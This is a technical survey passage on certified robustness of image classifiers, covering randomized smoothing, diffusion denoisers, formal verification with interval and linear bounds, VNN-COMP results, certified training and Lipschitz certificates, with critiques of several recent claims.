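Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "dog". An attacker shifts the photograph by a vector δ of length r. This shifts all the noisy copies by δ too, so copies far out in the direction of δ become more common and those on the opposite side become rarer.

The certificate has to allow for the worst arrangement of the 1% of copies that the network gets wrong. The shift adds the most wrong votes when these are the copies furthest in the direction of δ. A flat boundary at right angles to δ then separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

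Only the noise along δ matters for crossing a flat boundary, and this is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If a share p of the copies lies on the correct side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the photograph. After a shift of length r, the share of correct votes is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

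This stays above one half as long as r is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The label "dog" keeps at least 91% of the votes after a shift of 0.5 and 63% after a shift of 1.0. The radius grows slowly as the share of the vote rises. At the same σ, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99.9% gives 1.55.

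Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote share alone, because for any change longer than the radius, some base network with the same share would give a different answer. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. For example, Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose vote gives the same answer for every input, although its certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily small.

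### The statistical test

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a ResNet-50, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each image as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on the label's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), using the lower bound as p. Otherwise, abstain.

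Using fresh copies in the second step keeps the choice of label from biasing the count. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label, the lower bound on its probability is about 98.9%. At σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.14.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the true share is p, all n copies receive the label with probability pⁿ. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is therefore the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001, and the largest possible radius is

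$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big)\approx 3.81\,\sigma\quad\text{for } n=100{,}000 .$$

More samples raise this cap very slowly. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies of each image, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

### ImageNet results

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 for each noise level, on images with that amount of noise. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, with the largest possible radius calculated from the formula above.

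| σ | Largest radius | No attack | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ2 2.0 | ℓ2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but that radius is above the cap for σ = 0.50, and the detailed results list it under σ = 1.00. With 500 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points in the middle of the table.

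With noise of σ = 0.25, ResNet-50 classifies 67% of images correctly when there is no attack, and 49% are guaranteed to stay correct under any attack within radius 0.5. Accuracy under the strongest such attack can't exceed 67%, so the guarantee gap, the difference between that accuracy and the guaranteed 49%, is at most 18 points.

At radius 2.0, the smoothed network is certified correct on 19% of images, about the same as the 18.88% that Hadi Salman's adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly under AutoAttack. Salman's network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so it is not the strongest empirical defense at an ℓ2 limit.

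Each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, which agrees with the estimate in *RRISE* (2026).

Classifying an image without certifying it takes much less computation. With σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system classified 65% of images correctly and 23% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, a prediction took 15 seconds, accuracy rose to 69% and abstentions fell to 1%. Using only 100 copies lost little accuracy because most of the abstentions were on images that the vote with 10,000 got wrong.

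### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a single run of the same ResNet-50 on a clean picture has no certificate, even if the vote on that picture has a large certified radius.

The guarantee is also for an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, whereas a deployed system takes a finite sample. An attacker can therefore stay within the certified radius and still bring the vote close to a tie. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a shift of 1.1 can cut the label's share to about 55%. A sample of 100 copies usually can't distinguish this from a tie, so the system would abstain, which the certificate allows because it only limits wrong answers.

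The test also has at most a 0.1% chance of falsely certifying a given image. This chance comes from the noise drawn during certification, so an attacker cannot increase it by trying more changes to the picture. Cohen and colleagues give a correction for false certificates across a whole test set, which turns the 49% result into a lower bound of about 48% for those 500 images, with 99.9% confidence.

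*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without sampling error, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate would require many more samples. But when the vote is unanimous, the best case, cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the samples needed to certify the same radius. With the original 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The stronger objection is that each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network at any error rate.

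### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

An attacker who moves all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by the same amount t makes a change of ℓ2 length 388t. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ limit of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.00129\approx\frac{0.33}{255}.$$

This ℓ∞ limit is a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the original is the only 8-bit image within it. The ℓ2 certificate is still useful against concentrated changes. For example, it covers an attacker who changes 100 values by 12 levels each.

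Changing every value by one level, or 1/255, has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. The model with σ = 0.50 has 29% certified accuracy at 1.5, so its certified accuracy at 1/255 is probably just below 29%. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 6.09, which is more than any of the three models can certify. Certifying it with 100,000 samples would take σ of at least 1.6, and accuracy without an attack is already down to 44% at σ = 1.00.

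No conversion can give an ℓ∞ guarantee larger than R/√d from Gaussian noise and the vote share alone, where d is the number of pixel values. The corners of the ℓ∞ region are at a distance of ε√d from the picture. If that distance exceeds R, Cohen and colleagues' optimality result implies that some base network with the same vote share changes its answer at a corner.

Other kinds of noise do not avoid the problem. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists radius formulas for several. With p = 0.99 and the same standard deviation of 0.5, the formula for uniform noise gives an ℓ∞ radius nearly 400 times smaller than the one for Gaussian noise. Another distribution, built around the ℓ∞ norm, has a radius formula that doesn't contain d. But the typical size of its noise grows in proportion to d, so the noise has to be scaled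 down to keep the picture recognisable, and that shrinks the radius too.

Higher resolution also helps, because a larger picture remains recognisable under more noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling a picture's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius, since the classifier can first average each block of four pixels. But √d also doubles, so the equivalent ℓ∞ limit stays the same. The obstacle is therefore how much noise each pixel can carry before the picture becomes unrecognisable.

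### Better networks for noisy images

The radius formula holds for any base network, so a network that classifies noisy images better gets larger certificates. An ordinary ResNet-50 is a poor choice because it wasn't trained on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it gave only 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

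SmoothAdv (2019) combines smoothing with adversarial training by training the base network on attacked images as well as noisy ones. In the comparison compiled in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), it reached 56% at radius 0.5, seven points more than training with noise alone.

Salman and colleagues left the pretrained classifier unchanged and put a second network, a denoiser, in front of it. They trained the denoiser to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, then trained it further so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the original. The denoiser raised the ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy at 0.5 from 4% to 33%.

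The method also works without access to the classifier's weights. When Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser using other classifiers as stand-ins, certified accuracy still reached 31%. They also applied this approach to four commercial image-recognition services. The certificate again covers a new system, in this case the vote over denoised copies, rather than the service's own answer.

Earlier defences that cleaned up images before classification often failed under adaptive attacks because they tried to remove the attacker's change. The denoiser in this method has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) confirms that the certificate remains valid when a denoiser is placed before the classifier, because the two together count as the base network.

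Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such a model expects a picture scaled by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step of the process. To match the noise used in smoothing, they choose the step at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

multiply the noisy picture by √α, and pass it once through the diffusion model and then through the classifier. The pixel scale needs care. These diffusion models use values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1 on theirs, which gives α = 0.5. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius before reporting it.

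Generating an image normally takes hundreds of denoising steps, but here a single step gave better classification accuracy than using more steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra steps increase the variance of the results.

The table gives certified ImageNet accuracy as each method's designers reported it.

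| Base network | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with a trained denoiser | 33% | 6% | Not reported |
| Large transformer with a diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single model achieves all the figures in a row. The methods were also tested on different samples of images. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points.

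The 71.1% is a large advance at small radii, but the classifier is a 305-million-parameter transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy, not a ResNet-50. The denoiser has another 552 million parameters. Both the better classifier and the better denoiser contribute to the gain.

At radius 3.0, the diffusion method does worse than SmoothAdv. Part of the shortfall may be due to its smaller sample of 10,000 noisy copies of each image, compared with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used. At σ = 1.00 and 99.9% confidence, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows only three wrong labels among 10,000 copies, but about 100 among 100,000.

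### Claims from 2025 and 2026

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* reports 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, against 36.8% for ordinary smoothing. But Cohen and colleagues reported 49% for ordinary smoothing at that radius, which reduces the lead from about 19 points to 7. The paper's baseline figures for radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 almost exactly match those Cohen and colleagues published for 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

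Its certificates may also be invalid. With σ = 0.25, the paper reports 29.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, or six standard deviations. The standard test would need about seven billion noisy copies of each image to certify that radius. The paper offers a separate certificate, which requires a limit on how much the network can increase the distance between two inputs. It argues that each block at most doubles the distance, so a stack of blocks does too. But two such blocks can multiply the distance by four, and ten can multiply it by 1,024, so the argument doesn't prove the limit for the whole network that the certificate needs.

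*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at 3.0, compared with a fall from 69.8% to 29.2% for an older method with the same type of noise. These figures are not comparable with the ℓ2 results, because an ℓ1 limit permits fewer changes than an ℓ2 limit of the same size.

The method is faster because it treats the network as linear near each image and calculates how the noise passes through it. A real network is not linear over the distances the noise covers, so the calculation is approximate. The radius formula needs a guaranteed lower bound on the vote share, and an approximation provides one only if its error has a proven limit. Without that limit, the reported percentages are estimates of robustness, not certified accuracy.

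Hong and colleagues use different amounts of noise for different pixels and claim improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6%. This is a relative gain at large radii, such as a rise from 10% to about 28%. Their certified region extends further along the pixels with more noise, so it is no longer a ball. If the noise multipliers range from 0.5 to 2, the region reaches a distance of 2R in some directions but only 0.5R in others. An ℓ2 guarantee has to hold in every direction, so the comparable radius is 0.5R, even if the region is larger than a ball of radius R.

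Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid the noisy vote in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They classify the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image, and they claim certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that is competitive with or better than earlier results. Their formula gives a radius in feature space, which they convert to pixels using a limit on how much the feature extractor stretches distances near the image. If the feature radius is 2 and the extractor stretches distances by at most 10, the pixel radius is 0.2. The pixel certificate is valid only if that limit is a proven upper bound, and Cohen and colleagues describe computing such a bound as intractable for general networks.

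In a better-controlled comparison, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026) re-tested Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 on 2,048 ImageNet images, with 2,000 noisy copies of each. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 47.62%, close to the original 46%.

Their results for a diffusion denoiser with the same type of large transformer agree less well with earlier work. At σ = 0.5, they report 59.42% accuracy without an attack, while Carlini and colleagues report 77.1%. Carlini and colleagues got a similar 60.0% at σ = 1.0, so a difference in pixel scale could explain the mismatch. Either way, the two sets of results for this system should not be combined.

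### Guarantees for each image and guarantees on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a test that needs much less computation, which they call a proxy certificate. It uses a single noisy copy of the image and approves the image if the network's confidence in its label exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing test on a few hundred calibration images, which need no labels, and choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an image that the full test rejected.

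The proxy has to remain reliable when the incoming image is already under attack, so the threshold is stricter than the promised error rate. To keep false approvals below 5% at radius r, their basic version requires a rate on the calibration images below

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With σ = 0.5, this rate is 0.41% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. A calibration set needs about 1,200 images to establish a rate as low as 0.08%. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500 images, so the proxy approves nothing at radius 0.75. The table compares both tests on the ResNet-50.

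| ℓ2 radius | Full smoothing test | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.5 | 47.62% | 28.04% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | None |

The proxy reduces the work for each image from 2,000 passes through the network to 51, 50 of them to choose the label. But the guarantees in the two columns differ, because the full test has a small chance of error for each image, whatever the image shows, while the proxy's 5% is an average over all future images and over the choice of calibration images.

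At radius 0.14, the proxy approves 56% of images. If false approvals reached the limit of 5% of all images, about one approval in eleven would be wrong, but the measured rate was 2.29% of all images. The limit is an average, so errors could be concentrated in a rare class and exceed 5% there. The limit is also not guaranteed to hold when an attacker chooses which photographs to submit, because Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. They suggest uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets.

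*RRISE* makes a similar trade by training a network to predict how the vote would turn out, then using calibration images to turn the predictions into radii with a stated coverage rate. This rate describes the share of images whose radii are correct and does not prove that any one image's radius is correct. Emmanouilidis and colleagues' formula gives a radius for each point in feature space, but when data only approximately fits their model, their result instead bounds accuracy over the whole data distribution.

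The proxy can also serve as a first filter, with the full test run only on the images the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination approved 72.35% of images with an average of 829 passes per image, while the full test alone certified 70.06%. The images that the proxy approved have only the average guarantee, so the 72.35% can't count as certified in the same sense as the 70.06%.

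## Formal verification of convolutional networks

A formal verifier tries to prove that the original network's prediction is the same for every permitted picture. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a classifier that takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the picture. Formal verification uses no random samples, so its certificates have no statistical chance of error, although a bug or a rounding error in the software can still make one false.

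A verifier has to bound the smallest margin by which the correct label outscores any other within the permitted region. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, distinguish complete verifiers from incomplete ones. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example in every case, but the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier computes a conservative lower bound, which certifies the image if it is positive and otherwise leaves the case undecided.

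### Interval bounds

The simplest incomplete method gives every number in the network a range. At ε = 2/255, a pixel value of 100 becomes the range from 98 to 102. The verifier works out the resulting range for every unit in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the class scores. For a layer that computes Wz + b from its inputs z, the centre μ and radius r of each range change as follows:

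$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r .$$

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value, because uncertainty in an input widens the output's range whether the weight is positive or negative. A convolution is a layer of this form that uses the same few weights at every position. Most of these networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

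The true value always lies inside its range, so the method never certifies a picture wrongly. But the ranges are often much too wide, because they don't record which values vary together.

The interval method can fail to certify a picture even when the correct label always wins, because it bounds each unit separately and ignores how the units depend on each other. In a small example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and two identical units both compute max(0, x₁ + x₂). The next layer subtracts one unit from the other, so its output is always 0. The interval method puts x₁ + x₂ in [−2, 2] and each unit in [0, 2], so it puts the difference in [−2, 2], as if one unit could be at 2 while the other was at 0. If the correct label leads by 1.5 plus this difference, the true lead is always 1.5, but the interval method can't certify the picture because its lower bound on the lead is −0.5.

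This slack grows with depth, because at each layer the interval method treats every combination of values in the incoming ranges as possible. Suppose two values each lie in [−1, 1], and each layer replaces them with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. Two such layers return the original values, so after every second layer the true range is still [−1, 1]. But the interval method adds the two uncertainties each time, so its ranges widen by a factor of √2 per layer. After 16 layers, the number of weight layers in VGG-16, they are 256 times too wide.

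Wide layers make interval bounds looser. A late filter in VGG-16 has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. If their average absolute value is 0.02, input intervals of radius r produce an output interval of radius about 92r. An attacker with full control of those inputs could push one unit that far by matching the signs of its weights, but interval bounds are computed as if this could happen to every unit in every layer at once.

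ResNet's shortcut connections also loosen the bounds that the interval method computes. A block outputs F(x) + x, and the method adds the ranges of F(x) and x as if the two varied independently. For example, if F(x) = −x/2 and x lies in [−1, 1], the output lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but the method returns [−1.5, 1.5].

### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation keeps a formula for how each value depends on the inputs. Layers of the form Wz + b then cause no slack, and the sums and differences above come out right at any depth. The difficulty is the ReLU. When its input s is certainly positive the output is s, and when s is certainly negative the output is 0. If s can lie anywhere between a negative ℓ and a positive u, the unit is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output z with three straight lines:

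$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge s,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(s-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

In the example with two identical units, s = x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2], so each output is at most s/2 + 1. For the lower bound, a verifier can use any line λs with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the difference between the units is at most

$$\Big(\frac{s}{2}+1\Big)-\frac{s}{2}=1 ,$$

and by symmetry it is at least −1. The range has shrunk from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], which is enough to certify the picture with a lead of 1.5. Choosing λ = 0 or λ = 1 would have given [−2, 2] again. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent to make them as tight as it can.

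Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If s ≥ 0, both units output s, and if s ≤ 0, both output 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the verifier has proved that the difference is exactly 0. On a real network, the verifier splits an unstable unit into the same two cases, bounds each separately, and splits again wherever the bound is still too low. Fifty unstable units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, so the method works only if the bounds settle most branches early.

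Relaxing each unit separately also ignores links between units, such as the two units in the example always being equal. Maleki and colleagues recover some of these links by adding constraints on the products of selected pairs of values. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they report higher certified accuracy than with linear relaxation alone, and results competitive with α,β-CROWN. They also save time by computing slow bounds only for the rival labels that fast bounds can't rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this cut the average verification time by up to 86.30% and certified as many images as the slowest method.

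### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers run on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the sixth edition, which appears to be the latest with published results. The organizers scheduled a seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon.

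Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same under a given set of changes to one picture. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on the VGG-16 and ResNet benchmarks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel pictures.

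| Benchmark | Problems | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | At most six hours in total | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 seconds each | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 seconds each | 137 | 38 | 25 |

α,β-CROWN solved 100%, 64.5% and 87.5% of these problems under the competition's rules, which count a counterexample as a solution. These shares are not certified accuracies, because they include counterexamples and because the designers of the ResNet benchmarks chose images at random but left out those that were easy to certify. Kaulen and colleagues describe the three benchmarks without stating ε, which the specification files set.

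The VGG-16 result is the most likely to mislead. The verification problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing a single pixel affects only 576 of the roughly 3.2 million units in the first layer, so the values of nearly all the others are known exactly. The total of 17 proofs combines these easy problems with the hard ones, so it doesn't show that anyone can verify VGG-16 on whole pictures at the usual limit of 4/255.

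The ResNet problems come from the team behind α,β-CROWN. All three networks have eight residual blocks, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18. The team trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN, an earlier version of its bounds, which should make them easier to verify than ordinary ResNets. It then removed the pictures that CROWN alone could certify, which left harder problems. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 problems, or about 36, have known adversarial examples, and the team kept these to catch false proofs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 problems, so both attacks and proofs have probably failed on most of the 71 undecided pictures.

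Some tools claimed false proofs. On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 problems, so NNV must have claimed proofs for at least 19 of those. NNV still came first on this benchmark under the strict scoring, which required a counterexample to work exactly when the organisers replayed it. When the scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding differences between computers, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell from 1,900 to −1,140. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

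Another benchmark contains 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and a tool called CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

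### Training a network to be easy to verify

Adversarial training tends to produce networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It reached 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN couldn't verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, so the verifiable share could still be as high as about 26%. Spending 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images would take nearly four months on one machine.

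Certified training makes verification easier by including the bounds in the training loss. At each step, it computes interval bounds for the current network and takes the lowest possible lead of the correct label over each rival. It then calculates the ordinary loss as if those were the actual leads. The result, L_IBP, is never below the true worst-case loss, so lowering it pushes the network towards robustness and towards narrower ranges. (IBP stands for interval bound propagation.)

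Tighter bounds would seem a better choice for training, but in practice they give worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Recent methods therefore keep the loose intervals and combine them with adversarial examples, as their own method, AD-CERT, does:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

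The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7, and the student is a new network with the same architecture. The first term trains the student to assign an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher assigns the clean image. The second term trains the student to have tight intervals, and α sets the balance between the two terms. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply, because the network had become too hard to verify.

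### The guarantee gap within one network

Melis and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 networks with the same ℓ∞ limits, so the difference between the two directly measures the gap between accuracy under attack and accuracy that can be proved. RSLAD-CERT is a variant of AD-CERT that also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images. CC-DIST, an earlier method by Alessandro De Palma, matches the teacher's internal features instead of its final probabilities.

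| Training method | ε | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Guarantee gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| RSLAD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% | 3.91 |
| CC-DIST | 2/255 | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| RSLAD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.95% | 36.50% | 35.19% | 1.31 |
| CC-DIST | 8/255 | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% | 1.14 |

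The AD-CERT network for 8/255 misclassifies 4,631 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack breaks another 1,700. Verification proves 3,584 images robust, which leaves 85 undecided. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points. At 2/255, 331 images remain undecided.

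The most accurate network under AutoAttack at 8/255, the WideResNet with MeanSparse, scores 75.28%. This is about 39 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy, but less than one of those points is a guarantee gap. The adversarially trained CNN7 that served as the teacher reaches 41.99% under AutoAttack, about 33 points below the WideResNet, which is far larger and learned from hundreds of millions of generated images. Certified training accounts for the other five points or so. (Another table in the AD-CERT paper lists an 8/255 teacher with 42.48%, which would change this split by half a point.)

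Certified training reduces accuracy much more on clean images, where the student is 9.46 points less accurate than its teacher at 2/255 and 19.86 points less accurate at 8/255.

At 2/255, CC-DIST has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.80% to 69.97%. This range contains all of AD-CERT's, so these measurements don't show which network is more robust. The comparison may favour AD-CERT, because Melis and colleagues trained all three methods with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. De Palma reported 64.60% certified accuracy for CC-DIST with a different teacher.

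The next table gives the published baselines, which have no AutoAttack results. IBP trains with L_IBP alone. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and adversarial training for the rest. MTL-IBP adds the adversarial loss to L_IBP.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
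|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, mixing in adversarial examples raised certified accuracy by about nine points over IBP. At 8/255, it made almost no difference, and all six methods that use ReLU networks are within 0.6 points of one another. SortNet, which uses a different architecture that limits how fast its output can change, does better at 8/255, so 36% is not the upper limit for CIFAR-10 in general.

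AD-CERT leads the best earlier ReLU method by 0.48 points at 2/255 and 0.32 at 8/255. I would treat both results as ties until several training runs confirm the lead, because changing the random seed alone may make a larger difference.

CNN7 is also much smaller than a ResNet-50 or VGG-16. On TinyImageNet, with a perturbation size of 1/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 28.19%, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.14%, and its accuracy on clean images was 40.06%.

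### CLEVER scores

CLEVER, the score that Su and colleagues computed for their ImageNet networks, is meant to estimate robustness for networks that are too large to verify. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and tested it on ImageNet networks including ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The method starts from a limit on how quickly the correct label's lead over a rival can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is 4 and never falls by more than 20 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 4/20 = 0.2 can reverse it.

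A certificate would need a proof that the slope never exceeds 20. CLEVER instead estimates the maximum slope by measuring the slope at many random points near the picture and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the samples miss a small region where the lead falls at a rate of 40, the safe distance could be as short as 0.1, half the CLEVER score of 0.2.

Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it. Rounding the input before classification makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then samples only zero gradients and estimates that the nearest adversarial example is infinitely far away, although the network may be as easy to fool as before. CLEVER's designers replied that BPDA, which computes gradients as if the rounding step were absent, solves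 this problem. BPDA helps when the evaluator knows which step masks the gradients, but the score is still an estimate from samples.

The original results already gave reason for caution. Weng and colleagues reported better scores for networks protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, even though Carlini and Wagner had shown that this defence adds no significant robustness.

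### Legal and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples. The article doesn't require a proof of robustness and sets no ε or minimum robust accuracy, so adversarial training or a detector could be part of how a provider complies.

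ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove properties of a neural network, such as the stability of its output over a stated range of inputs. It sets no pass mark, so assessors still have to decide which changes to cover and how many images need a proof.

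## Residual networks built to limit their own sensitivity

A much cheaper certificate than interval bounds uses one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L. This is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all images } x,x'.$$

Here f(x) is the list of class scores. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin M. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, the lead shrinks by at most √2·s, which happens when the leading score falls by s/√2 and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. The label therefore stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

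$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.21. Unlike a CLEVER score, this certificate needs a proven upper limit on L.

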